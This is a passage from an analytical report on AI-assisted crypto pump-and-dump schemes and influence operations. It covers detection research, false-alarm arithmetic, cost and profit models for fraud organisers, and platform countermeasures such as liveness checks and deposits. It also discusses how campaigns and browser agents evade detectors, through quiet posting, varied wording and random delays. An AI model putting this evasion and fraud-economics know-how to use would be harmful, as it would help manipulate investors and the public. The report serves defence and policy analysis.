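| Accounts and devices | Shared devices, phone numbers and network addresses | Leave it, and add traces of their own |
| Network structure | Tight clusters of accounts that support each other | Probably weaken it |
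| Trades | A sudden rush of buying | Leave it |
| Blockchain records | Money moving between linked addresses | Leave it |

Trades and blockchain records mostly help against pumps, so defenders have more to work with there than against influence operations.

### Catching a pump

Many members of a pump group are in such a hurry to buy that they place orders that accept any price. La Morgia and colleagues built a detector that looks for a surge in these "rush orders", along with jumps in price and trading volume. They tested it on 317 known pumps.

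*Real-Time Machine Learning Detection of Telegram-Based Pump-and-Dump Schemes* (Bolz, Patsias and colleagues, 2025) describes a model meant to identify the target coin before the organiser names it. An organiser who buys a coin in advance and places orders to sell it during the pump causes unusual market activity. The model measures how far each coin's current trades and waiting orders depart from their recent average, then ranks the coins.

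In *PumpSense*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) worked from the announcements instead. They read 283,017 Telegram messages from 39 public groups, labelled the 2,246 that started a pump, and trained a simple model on the words in and around them.

| Study | Evidence | When the alarm comes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolz and colleagues | Trades and waiting orders | 20 seconds before the pump | Coin in the top five in 24 of 43 pumps (56%) |
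| Bolz and colleagues | Trades and waiting orders | 1 minute before the pump | Coin in the top five in 19% of pumps |
| Mahrous and Di Pietro | Telegram messages | Usually at the announcement itself | Found 88% of announcements; 71% of alarms were correct |
| La Morgia and colleagues | Trades | Within 25 seconds of the start | Found 91.2% of pumps; 98.2% of alarms were correct |

The trading detector is the most accurate, and it is much faster than an earlier one that used hourly data and took half an hour on average. But an alarm after 25 seconds would have come too late for anyone who bought BVB, the football coin described earlier, on the way up, because its price peaked after 18 seconds. When La Morgia and colleagues shortened the interval to five seconds, the detector found only 72.9% of pumps. A warning after 25 seconds is more useful in slower pumps, and about half of the pumps that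 Dhawan and Putniņš studied took more than a minute and a half to peak.

Predicting which coin will be pumped would give more warning, but Bolz and colleagues' model had an easier task than an exchange would. It chose from the pumped coin and 50 others picked at random, so guessing would have put the right coin in the top five about 10% of the time. A minute before the pump, the model did so only about twice as often.

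The message detector takes about nine millionths of a second to check a message and its neighbours, which is fast enough to monitor many groups at once. In the main test, it also had the five messages that followed each announcement, which a live system would have to wait for. Mahrous and Di Pietro got their best result with those later messages included, so live accuracy may be somewhat lower.

AI also helps with the next step, finding the coin's name in the announcement. A common older method, which searches the text for known coin symbols, failed on all 420 announcements in the test, partly because some coins have symbols such as FOR and AT. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, named the right coin 96% of the time.

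An organiser who used AI to write the announcements would probably be only slightly harder to detect. The phrase "minutes left" appeared in 41% of the passages around a pump announcement, compared with 2% of other passages. AI could reword the countdown, but members would still need to understand what to buy, where and when, and they would still have to buy at the same moment.

### What a public group gives away

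Researchers can study these messages because pump groups recruit in public. The groups that La Morgia and colleagues followed let anyone join without approval, including staff of exchanges and regulators. Organisers accept this exposure because they need a steady supply of new buyers. Ten groups announced about 70% of the pumps that Mahrous and Di Pietro found, so watching a few large groups would reveal most of the pumps in a sample like theirs.

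A group that goes private loses much of its supply of newcomers, whose buying raises the price. Outsiders can also still see some of its activity. Mahrous and Di Pietro note that public groups often repost messages from private ones after a short delay. The trades stay visible too. When La Morgia and colleagues ran their detector on the rest of their market data, it flagged 86 events that they couldn't match to any announcement. They believe nearly all were pumps by private groups or by groups that had deleted their messages. Nobody can confirm this without the messages, and some may have been false alarms.

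AI might let an organiser recruit buyers in separate conversations instead of in a public channel. Defenders would have no public announcement to read, but the buyers would still have to buy the same thinly traded coin at about the same time. On a blockchain, the organiser would also have to send money to the addresses that buy early and collect the proceeds afterwards. Cernera and colleagues linked 27 honeypot operations by following such transfers.

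### Accounts that are too alike

An influence operation causes no price jump for defenders to detect, so they compare accounts with each other. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) assume that genuine users act more or less independently. If two accounts behave much more alike than independent people would, they may be following the same plan.

To measure this, the researchers list what each account did, such as which posts it re-shared. They give rare items more weight than popular ones, because thousands of people may share a popular post but few share an obscure one. They then calculate how much each pair of accounts overlaps, keep only the strongest links (the top 0.5% in some tests) and look for clusters.

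In one test, the researchers linked accounts that repeatedly tweeted about cryptocurrencies in the same half-hour periods. One cluster promoted the coins Verge, Enjin and DigiByte in the week of 15 December 2017. The coins' prices jumped after bursts of synchronised tweets, but the researchers couldn't show that the tweets caused the rises.

Finding similar posts doesn't establish why people posted them. In another test, the largest cluster on one day was 404 accounts that had used the same app to tweet at Donald Trump about gun deaths. People who press the share button on a news site also post identical messages. Searching for automated accounts can't replace searching for similar ones, because in two of the three cases where the researchers could check, bot-detection software classified most of the coordinated accounts as human.

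Busy accounts also overlap by chance. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, correct for this by randomly reassigning items to accounts while keeping each account as active and each item as popular as before. Repeating this many times shows how much overlap to expect between two unrelated accounts.

Two pairs of accounts in data on a Cuban operation show why the correction matters. Both pairs scored about 0.74 for hashtag similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair, so the score was no reason to suspect the more active pair.

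Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine operations that platforms had identified. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75, but its scores ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34, worse than guessing, for an Iranian one. Only about half of the 9,822 campaign accounts had been active enough for the method to assess.

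### When no two messages match

Comparing accounts is easiest when they repeat each other's words, links or hashtags, but language models make such repetition unnecessary. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested what signs of coordination remain without it. They added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. An AI wrote the campaigns' posts, all about fictional events, and mixed them with ordinary posts. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find.

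Searching for identical text detected copy-and-paste campaigns perfectly, but did no better than guessing when each channel had its own version of the message. Detectors of shared links and of simultaneous posting also worked only on campaigns that left those traces.

Comparing meaning worked much better. The researchers used software that places sentences with similar meanings close together, even if one is in English and the other in Russian. This method had a perfect AUC of 1.0 for every campaign in which each channel pushed the message four times a day, including bilingual ones.

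Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. When each channel pushed a vague claim once a day, the AUC was still 0.94 or 0.87, depending on the writing style. But an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. The others were ordinary channels that happened to resemble each other. An organiser who keeps every account this quiet needs four times as many accounts to publish the same number of messages. The extra accounts cost little at the prices described earlier, but each starts without an audience.

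The false alarms were also uneven across political groups. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest of these campaigns, the detector had to flag 16.6% of ordinary channels. It flagged 30% of the ordinary channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. During the war between Iran and Israel, a detector that compared wording instead of meaning flagged five of the eight Israeli channels, though that sample is too small to give a reliable rate. The likely cause is that some communities relay the same news agencies or repeat each other's reports. A platform that lowered its threshold to catch quiet campaigns would therefore wrongly flag channels from some political groups far more often than others.

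### Recognising the AI itself

Another approach is to check whether software wrote the posts, but people are poor judges of this. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites a finding that they recognise AI text 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Software does better if it can read enough of an account's posts. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, then trained detectors to tell the copies from the originals. They tested the detectors on AI-run Twitter accounts that other researchers had found. The best AUC for single posts was only 0.72, but averaging the scores of all an account's posts raised it to 0.99, and 20 posts were enough for about 0.97.

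Those Twitter accounts had posted messages that revealed they were AI, and they used older models. Accounts that use current models are probably harder to catch. In the researchers' data, the larger of two models was also somewhat harder to detect. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn against using their detector for automatic bans because it can mistake real people for bots. It also can't distinguish a campaign from a person who has a chatbot polish their posts.

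An agent that operates an account through a web browser leaves technical traces too. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix et al., 2026) tested six AI agents between January and May 2026 on websites protected by CAPTCHAs and other anti-bot checks. Some agents passed every check, but combining details of the network connection and the browser was enough to tell all six from human visitors and from each other. Features meant to disguise the agents often made them easier to spot. The human examples came from the researchers' own computers, so a platform with millions of varied visitors would probably make more mistakes.

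The way an agent clicks, scrolls and pauses can reveal which model is running it. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) compared agents running on 14 models. Their best F1 score was 96%. An F1 score is high only if a detector finds most of what it is looking for and raises few false alarms. Random delays between actions lowered the score, but retraining the detector on delayed examples restored most of the lost accuracy. A detector trained on agents that used one browser-control program did little better than chance on agents that used another, so a platform would have to keep collecting new examples.

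These traces show that software is operating an account, but this will become weaker evidence of manipulation as more people let agents browse for them. The traces may be more useful for comparing accounts. A hundred supposedly unrelated people who all run the same model through the same program, from a few shared devices, would still look suspicious.

The evidence on network structure comes mainly from simulations and is mixed. In the experiment by Orlando and colleagues, agents that could identify their teammates returned each other's attention more often and wrote each other more positive comments, which would make them easier to detect as a cluster. But *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) describes simulated bots designed to form realistic social ties. Detectors that rely on connections between accounts had F1 scores of 60 to 70% on these bots, compared with 85 to 95% on older datasets.

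Results like these depend on how realistic the simulated users are. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated part of their test inside a simulated Telegram, and every detector failed, including the one that had found similar campaigns perfectly among real channels. The main reason was that the simulated ordinary channels, all written by one model, resembled each other about 40 times as much as real ones did. If people use AI to write more of their own posts, real platforms could become more like the simulation.

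### Meta's judgement and its blind spot

Meta detected the AI-assisted networks described in its August 2026 report through their behaviour, technical traces and connections. It says these are difficult to mask entirely, even with AI, and concludes that behavioural detection methods "remain effective". It also warns that defenders' advantage is "likely not indefinite", and expects the scale of operations and how fast they adapt to matter more than the quality of their content.

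But Meta's report can only include campaigns that Meta noticed, so we can't use it to estimate what share of campaigns Meta catches. The report does show that using AI for text and pictures isn't enough to hide a campaign.

Outsiders can avoid this problem by running tests in which they know in advance which accounts are fake. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake engagement on Facebook and Instagram, and most of the accounts involved were still online five weeks later. Meta's investigators may give sellers of fake likes less attention than a foreign government's campaign, so this result is not a detection rate for influence operations. But it casts doubt on the assumption that Meta finds most fake accounts quickly.

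### Why an accurate detector flags so many real people

Most accounts on a platform are genuine, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It flags 9,500 fake accounts and 9,900 genuine ones, so about half of the flagged accounts belong to real people.

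Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Situation | Fake accounts flagged | Real accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 50,000 accounts are fake instead of 10,000 | 47,500 | 9,500 | 17% |
| The detector wrongly flags 5% of real accounts | 9,500 | 49,500 | 84% |
| Two detectors with unrelated errors must agree | 9,025 | 99 | 1% |

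If AI only increased the number of fake accounts, a flagged account would be more likely to be fake, although reviewers would have 57,000 accounts to check instead of 19,400. But AI can also make fake accounts look more like real ones, and a platform that wants to catch as many as before then has to flag more real accounts by mistake. At the error rates from the Telegram campaign that was hardest to detect, about 95% of the flagged accounts would be real.

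Requiring two detectors to agree helps a lot, but only if they make different mistakes. A channel that relays agency reports may match other channels in wording, meaning and timing, so three detectors could flag it for the same innocent reason. A match in meaning between accounts that also share a device is stronger evidence, because relaying the same news doesn't explain the shared device.

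## Estimating the change in cost, profit and number of campaigns

AI makes some of an organiser's costs much cheaper and leaves others almost unchanged, so the total saving depends on how the organiser was spending money before. Suppose AI can take over work that makes up a share s of the total cost, and makes that work k times cheaper. The same campaign then costs:

**new cost = old cost × [(1 − s) + s / k]**

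With k = 10, a campaign with s = 0.6 costs 46% of what it did before, and one with s = 0.9 costs 19%. Improving the software further soon adds little. At s = 0.6, raising k from 10 to 1,000 lowers the cost only from 46% to 40%, because 40% of the original cost goes on things that AI doesn't replace.

The formula assumes that the campaign stays the same. Changes in revenue per campaign and in the number of campaigns must be estimated separately, and for a pump-and-dump they matter more than the change the formula calculates.

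### A small pump organiser

Over 45 days, the organiser of the 27 linked honeypot operations made just under $3,000 on each after transaction fees. One person working eight hours every day would have had about 13 hours for each operation. At a guessed $20 an hour, that labour would cost about $270, and the middle case below adds a little for promotion.

| Assumption | Basis | Low | Middle | High |
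|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take per operation, after transaction fees | Measured, rounded | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Work and promotion per operation | Guessed | $150 | $300 | $600 |
| Share of that cost AI can take over (s) | Guessed | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| How many times cheaper AI makes it (k) | Guessed | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| Increase in the take from better recruiting | Guessed | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| **Profit before AI** | Calculated | $2,850 | $2,700 | $2,400 |
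| **Profit with AI** | Calculated | $2,890 | $3,162 | $4,435 |
| **Change** | Calculated | +1% | +17% | +85% |

All three cases assume that the chance of a campaign being stopped stays the same. The increase in revenue is the least certain guess, because the WhatsApp test by Gressel and colleagues was small and didn't involve asking anyone for money.

It is also the guess that matters most. The next table starts from the middle case, where the organiser gains $462 per operation, and changes one assumption at a time:

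| Assumption changed | Gain with the low value | Gain with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the take | $162 | $1,662 |
| Work and promotion per operation | $381 | $624 |
| Share AI can take over | $408 | $543 |
| How many times cheaper | $420 | $478 |

An organiser could also use the time saved to run more operations. In the middle case, the effort once needed for 27 operations would be enough for 58. If each one still took in $3,000, the profit over 45 days would rise from $72,900 to about $166,000. But if the organiser could only draw on the same members with the same money, the 58 operations would take in the same $81,000 as the 27 did, for the same total effort, and profit would not rise.

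### A contractor with a payroll

Wages are a much larger part of an influence contractor's costs. The best figures are for the US desk of the Internet Research Agency. Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory’s U.S. operations* (2017) summarises estimates by the Russian magazine RBC, which put salaries at close to $1 million a year and advertisements and local activists at another $200,000. Salaries would then be about 83% of the total. Nextgov's *Russia’s Troll Factory Also Paid for 100 Activists in the US* (2017), which draws on the same investigation, gives a total of $2.3 million over two years, mostly for staff.

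These figures are lower than the $1.9 million a year estimated earlier from the agency's average spending per employee. They are also hard to reconcile with the salaries RBC reported of $1,400 to $2,100 a month, at which the 90 people who worked on the US at the peak would have cost $1.5 million to $2.3 million a year. The desk may have been much smaller for most of the period, which could explain the difference. The formula depends only on the proportions.

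An older source, *Documents Show How Russia's Troll Army Hit America*, suggests a lower payroll share. It reports that the whole agency was on course to spend more than $10 million in 2014 and planned to pay half of it in cash. Musser interprets the cash as mainly salaries, which would put payroll at about 50% of spending.

AI can't do all the work that paid staff do. In the Myanmar scam division, 87% of the staff handled scripted conversation, so this report uses 87% as the high case for the share of work AI could do. The share is probably smaller at a contractor that also employs analysts and designers. The values of k come from Musser's model of people reviewing AI drafts.

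| Assumption | Basis | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost before AI | RBC's estimate | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Payroll share of cost | Low and high from reported budgets, middle guessed | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| Share of payroll AI can take over | Guessed; high value measured in a scam division | 40% | 70% | 87% |
| How many times cheaper (k) | Guessed, within the range of Musser's model | 2 | 3 | 10 |
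| **Share of total cost AI can take over (s)** | Calculated | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| **Cost with AI, compared with before** | Calculated | 90% | 69% | 35% |
| **Annual cost with AI** | Calculated | $1.08 million | $825,000 | $420,000 |

No single assumption dominates this result. Starting from the middle case, changing the share of payroll that AI can take over moves the remaining cost between 82% and 61%. Changing k moves it between 77% and 58%, and changing payroll's share of total cost moves it between 77% and 61%. The share of payroll that AI can take over has a slightly larger effect than the other two, and it is the only one of the three with no evidence from an influence operation. A contractor's timesheets would therefore improve this estimate more than another benchmark of how well models write.

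Whether the contractor or the sponsor keeps the saving depends on competition. Suppose the contractor used to charge $1.44 million, which is cost plus a guessed margin of 20%. If the fee stays the same, profit in the middle case rises from $240,000 to $615,000. If rivals also use AI and bid the margin back down to 20%, the fee falls to $990,000 and the profit to $165,000. The contractor would then earn less per contract than before AI, and the sponsor would pay $450,000 less.

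### Why cheap fraud can pay badly

The same thing could happen to pump organisers, and perhaps worse. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, made the argument about phishing, in which criminals trick people into typing their passwords into fake websites. Press reports described it as easy money. The two Microsoft researchers compared it to a fishing ground that anyone may use, where each boat has reason to catch more than the stock can stand. Their argument has five premises:

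1. **The pool is finite.** Phishers can steal only so much money, and it takes time for more to become available.
2. **Each theft shrinks the pool.** A dollar stolen is gone, and the victim may guard any remaining money more carefully, so one theft can put more than a dollar out of reach.
3. **Nobody can fence it off.** A phisher can't stop others from emailing the same people.
4. **More effort costs more.** The main cost is what the phisher could have earned by doing something else.
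5. **People come and go freely.** They take up phishing while it pays better than their alternatives, and stop when it doesn't.

Newcomers therefore keep arriving until the average phisher earns only what he could have made elsewhere. If someone automates the work, the first users profit until others copy them. The extra effort then depletes the pool further, and the total amount stolen falls. Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* quotes Herley as saying that more automation means a lower barrier to entry and a lower return.

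This last step holds only if fraudsters are already overfishing. An invented example shows why. Suppose the first hour of work brings in $20, and the average take per hour falls steadily to zero as the total approaches 1,000 hours. People join until the average take equals the cost of an hour's work:

| Cost of an hour's work | Hours' worth of work | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 250 | $3,750 |
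| $10 | 500 | $5,000 |
| $5 | 750 | $3,750 |
| $1 | 950 | $950 |

Automation that lowers the cost from $15 to $10 increases the total stolen, because there is still plenty left to take. Further cost reductions below $10 decrease the total stolen. In every row, the total stolen barely covers the fraudsters' costs.

Herley and Florêncio considered the objection that phishing was still in the early, rising part of this curve. They replied that newcomers would keep arriving until that phase ended, unless costs were too high or something kept people out. They also cited a survey in which 66% of the population had already received phishing emails, to argue that few people were left untouched. This reply is weaker for AI, because software that can hold long conversations cheaply may reach people who ignored every mass email. That would enlarge the pool of potential victims and put fraudsters back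 on the rising part of the curve for a time.

Herley and Florêncio used the example of English privateers to answer another objection, that the profits from a new crime may take decades to fall to a normal level. The privateers raided Spanish and French ships from 1625 to 1630 with their government's permission. Competition from others eliminated their unusually high profits within four years, even though the work was dangerous and information travelled slowly.

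Their own estimate of phishing losses fits the theory. From measurements of how many people entered passwords on phishing sites, they put annual US losses at about $61 million, roughly a fiftieth of a widely quoted survey estimate. That is about $540 for each of the 113,000 participants that other researchers had counted in one underground market. They warned that the total could be wrong by a factor of two or more, and some of those participants were presumably committing other kinds of crime. An essay that Schneier quotes in *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* extends the argument to spam and password theft in general, and finds that a few criminals do well and most struggle.

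### Are pumps overfished?

Pumps depend on late buyers, and only a limited number of people will buy an unknown coin in a hurry, so the first premise holds fairly well. The second is more doubtful, because losing money doesn't always make people careful, and some pump members return and lose more.

The third premise depends on the type of pump. A Telegram channel is a partial barrier to entry, since only its administrators can announce a coin to its members. The honeypot market seems to have a similar barrier. Cernera and colleagues found that only 1,062 addresses had created all 1,492 honeypot tokens. By following transfers, they could group 1,661 of the 2,629 operations into 70 clusters, the four largest of which each contained more than 100 operations. The average profit of $2,721 for a day or two of work is also far more than organisers should earn under open competition, though those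 who never managed to build a channel don't appear in the data.

Pump.fun has no such barrier. Anyone can launch a token for a few dollars, and traders see all the launches in the same place. Creators there made an estimated $142 per launch, before paying for their scripts. The gap between $2,721 and $142 fits Herley and Florêncio's argument, although the two markets also differ in other ways.

If AI makes it easier to build a following, established organisers of honeypot groups would face more competition, and their profits could move towards those on pump.fun.

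### Crowding on pump.fun

*Manufactured Authenticity* counts about 4.32 million wallets that created at least one token on pump.fun between January 2024 and April 2026. Of these, 87.6% launched only one token, while the most active 0.1% produced 26.6% of all launches. The number of one-time creators is probably too high, because heavy users change wallets. Among the wallets that launched tokens fastest, 55% had a recorded history of less than two weeks.

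Tokens now succeed less often. A token succeeds, or "graduates", when it reaches the 85 SOL threshold and moves to an ordinary exchange. The figures come from *Pump.fun sees rapid decline in graduating tokens as memecoin frenzy fizzles out* (The Block), *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026) and *Pump.fun activity craters 80% in three months* (The Block, 2026).

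| Period | Share of tokens that graduated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 2.1% | The Block |
| Peak of launches and trading | 1.6% | The Block |
| Late February 2025 | 0.7% | The Block |
| September 2025 | 0.66% | Marino and colleagues |
| June 2026 | 0.26% | The Block |

Too many launches may explain part of the fall in the graduation rate, but not all of it. If the same buyers were choosing among more tokens, the rate would fall while the number of graduates stayed about the same. The number also fell, from 24,008 in January 2025 to 4,338 in September, which means buyers were leaving. By June 2026 the platform's revenue had dropped to $800,000 a day from $4.8 million six months earlier. The Block assumes that much of the money had moved to perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date for betting on a price.

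Creators left too, but more slowly. If the 1.6% graduation rate at the peak applied to January 2025, there were about 1.5 million launches that month. Marino and colleagues counted 655,770 in September, from 243,123 creator addresses. On that estimate, launches fell by a little over half while graduations fell by more than four-fifths. A creator can profit by selling before graduation, so the fall in graduations doesn't directly measure the fall in profit. Still, the slow exit fits Herley and Florêncio's expectation that some phishers would carry on at a loss because they hoped to get lucky or believed the stories about easy money. Creators can easily keep trying, because a launch costs only a few dollars.

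They also suggested that experienced phishers might earn more from selling services to hopeful beginners than from phishing. The market in pump.fun scripts could work the same way, because a seller gets paid whether or not the buyer's token attracts anyone.

Competition may also explain why fake comments, which were cheap and common, were associated with almost no extra profit. Fake trades were associated with a large extra profit but were rare, which Luo and colleagues think is because they cost more to run. If agents made fake trading as cheap as fake commenting, many more creators would use it, and a busy-looking token would stand out less. Fees would still limit this, since even with better software, creators would pay them on every fake trade.

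### Sponsors don't run out like fish

Influence contractors compete for a pool of money that sponsors are willing to spend, which is finite in any one year. One contractor's fee doesn't reduce next year's budget the way overfishing reduces a fish stock, and a sponsor who can't tell whether a campaign worked has no bad result that would lead them to spend less. Herley and Florêncio distinguish a commons from a fixed pool that more and more people share, and the contractors' market is closer to the fixed pool. New contractors would push fees down without reducing total spending.

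If sponsors' total spending and the size of each campaign stayed the same, and competition lowered prices by the full saving, the number of campaigns would rise by 11% in the low case, 45% in the middle case and 186% in the high case. Sponsors might instead keep the savings and buy no more campaigns than before. Lower prices might also attract sponsors who previously couldn't afford a campaign, which would increase the number further.

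Influence operations share a limited resource, the audience's attention and trust. Each network of fake local residents gives people another reason to doubt a stranger's post, which makes the next network less persuasive. The organiser of a crypto pump-and-dump notices this kind of depletion within minutes because the coin doesn't sell, but a contractor running an influence operation for a fixed fee may never notice it. The pressure that should eventually drive people out of pump-and-dumps is therefore much weaker in influence operations, and an overcrowded market could stay that way for years.

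### Three views of what changes

Some people expect cheap content to change little because distribution is the scarce part. The estimate for pumps supports this view. In the middle case, making all of the organiser's work free would add $300 to an operation's profit, as much as a 10% rise in the take. The pump.fun data in *Manufactured Authenticity* also support it. Creators who relied most on stock promotional phrases had the highest share of tokens with replies (71.6%) but the lowest share that graduated (1.10%), and ownership of their tokens was no more widely spread. The link with replies disappeared once the paper allowed for launch month, description length and whether there was a picture.

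A saving of 10% to 65% is significant for a contractor, but it doesn't bring a campaign more readers. Musser also notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than writing for it, so a real contractor's saving would be nearer the low end of that range.

A second view is that automated coordination makes new kinds of campaign possible. Something like this has already happened on pump.fun. The fastest group of creators in *Manufactured Authenticity* launched a median of 29 tokens per active day, about five minutes apart, usually without any stock promotional text. About 3.2% of their tokens graduated, compared with 1.5% for slower creators who wrote more varied descriptions. Launching many tokens quickly seems to work better than preparing one carefully, though the fast creators may also have put more money into their tokens. Mongardini and Mei found staged campaigns.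 Of the tokens whose organisers went on to exploit buyers, 62.9% had earlier shown wash trading or small purchases designed to make the price jump.

Scripts were enough for all this, but they have limits. Marino and colleagues found that a token was most likely to graduate if it had reached a given level through a few large trades. Past the middle of the process, tokens with a lot of bot-like trading did worse than others. Agents could add conversation, for instance with a separate group of fake investors for every target. That would be a new kind of campaign, and at 58 operations instead of 27 it might also find the new buyers that the small organiser needs. This is plausible, but there is no documented case so far.

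Another view is that the main change is in who can afford a campaign. By the contractor estimate, a cheaper version of the Internet Research Agency would still cost $825,000 a year, far more than a local politician or a small business could afford, but a newcomer doesn't have to buy one. Several of the influence operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 had only one known operator. Some parts of a fraud are cheap too. A trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a fake investment website cost a little over $200.

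Large sponsors also can't easily buy a technical advantage. Musser calculated that even a government running many campaigns a year would be unlikely to save money by training its own model, since a cheaper model that anyone can adapt does nearly as well. A one-person operation can therefore write about as well as a state agency, but it can't pay for the staff, advertising and local institutions that gave the more successful campaigns their audiences.

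This third view fits the evidence on influence operations best, provided that "afford" means being able to run a campaign rather than being able to reach many people with it. Launch platforms had already let almost anyone run a pump before AI agents could do much.

### Harm without profit

An organiser's profit is a poor measure of the damage. Late buyers in ordinary pumps lost far more than the organisers probably gained, because faster traders also took a share. Even if competition eliminated organisers' profits, people who bought at the top would still lose money.

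Failure also costs the operators little. A failed honeypot operation costs about $10, so one success can pay for hundreds of failures. A campaign that catches three people instead of 30 brings in little income, but those three people still lose some or all of their savings.

Herley and Florêncio thought that phishing did more damage by eroding trust in email and online shopping than through the money stolen. They pointed out, not quite seriously, that encouraging everybody to phish could reduce the amount stolen. Suppose that, in the invented example, each hour's worth of fraud also costs the public $5 in wasted time and lost trust. When the cost of the work falls from $15 to $1, the amount stolen drops from $3,750 to $950, but the total harm rises from $5,000 to $5,700 because there is almost four times as much fraud.

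Nobody has measured the equivalent of that $5 for influence operations. It would include the time journalists and election officials spend checking invented stories, and the suspicion that falls on real people who share a fake network's opinions. A campaign with 500 followers may cause some of this harm without changing any votes, and a sponsor who wants to spread distrust might count the harm as a return on the money.

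## Which countermeasures scale

A defence that copes with ten campaigns may fail against ten thousand. A countermeasure scales if the defender's cost per fake account or message stays flat or falls as volume grows, and the attacker has to pay a significant amount for each one. A flat cost for the defender isn't enough. If checking a message costs a platform 50 cents at any volume, and producing one costs the attacker a tenth of a cent, then an attacker who spends $1 costs the platform $500 in checks.

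Honest users pay too, in lost privacy, exclusion or wrongful bans.

| Measure | Defender's cost per extra fake | Attacker's cost per extra fake | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone verification | Near zero | Usually cents | Less anonymity |
| Liveness check on suspicious accounts | Near zero | Under a minute of a person's time | Face or fingerprint checks |
| Proof of a distinct person | Near zero | Another person's identity | Excludes people without documents |
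| Refundable deposit | Near zero | The deposit, if caught | Excludes people with little money |
| Limits on new accounts | Near zero | Waiting time | Newcomers reach few people |
| Trading halts and delistings | Low once automated | Lost proceeds | Holders can't sell |
| Closing organisers' channels | One investigation per organiser | A new audience | Wrongly closed channels |
| Bans by AI developers | Low | Nothing, with an open-weight model | Monitoring of private requests |
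| Labels and watermarks | Near zero | Nothing, if the attacker removes them | Suspicion of legitimate AI use |
| Shared indicators | Falls with each partner | Replacing what the indicator identifies | Mistakes spread between companies |
| Human review and fact-checks | Flat but high | Almost nothing | Delays and wrongful removals |

### Checks on accounts

Phone verification is the common baseline on TikTok, Telegram, X and Instagram. It meets both conditions, but the attacker usually pays only cents per account. A platform can raise the price by rejecting virtual numbers or allowing fewer accounts per number. Families who share a phone might then lose access, and activists who had to show identification to buy a SIM card could lose their anonymity.

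In 2026, Reddit and X added checks for accounts that look automated. X checks accounts that show what it calls "unusual or automated-looking activity" (MediaPost, *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026). It asks for a selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID, and plans to accept a wave of the hand at the camera (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, 2026).

Reddit's human verification, announced in March, uses Face ID or a passkey, a login credential stored on a device. Accounts that fail may be restricted, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026) lists unusually fast posting among the triggers for verification.

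A check of this kind shows that a person was present, but not that the person has only one account. A worker with a phone could pass it for one account after another. If each check took 30 seconds and the worker earned $6 an hour, 1,000 checks would cost $50. The check still brings back some of the labour that agents had removed, though convincing AI-made video could weaken the selfie version.

The main advantage of asking suspected accounts to complete a short check is that mistakes do little harm. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 9,900 genuine accounts along with 9,500 fake ones. Banning them all would be unacceptable, but a 30-second check would take the genuine users about 83 hours in total. A platform can therefore check accounts on much weaker evidence than it would need for a ban, as long as people without a suitable device have another way to pass.

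Requiring proof of a distinct person goes further, because the system has to recognise someone who comes back for a second account. The 80 people on the Internet Research Agency's US project could then have opened only 80 accounts themselves and would have needed other people's identities for the remaining 1,200. Reddit is considering World ID, which scans people with an orb-shaped device, and outside companies that check government documents. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, promised that no system would reveal a user's real identity to Reddit or their Reddit activity to the company doing the check.

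Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but they list serious problems. Millions of people online have no identification, biometric data creates privacy risks, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. Rules that require real names endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified people post anonymously and repeating the check periodically.

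A refundable deposit would raise an attacker's costs without identifying anyone. Suppose a platform took a $5 deposit from each new user and returned it after a year unless it had removed the account for deception. The fake investment group with 50 members would then cost up to $294.50 instead of $44.50. An organiser who lost every deposit would have to use the group on at least 54 targets, instead of nine, to recover the money. The deposit would matter little to a state sponsor, since deposits on the Internet Research Agency's 1,280 accounts would have come to $6,400, about 4% of the project's probable monthly spending.

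An honest user who deposits $5 and has a 1% chance of a wrongful ban has an expected loss of only 5 cents, but some people can't spare $5 for a year. A platform that kept banned users' deposits would also profit from its own mistakes, so an outside body should hold the money. Schroeder and colleagues propose a simpler version, a symbolic subscription fee, which honest users would not get back.

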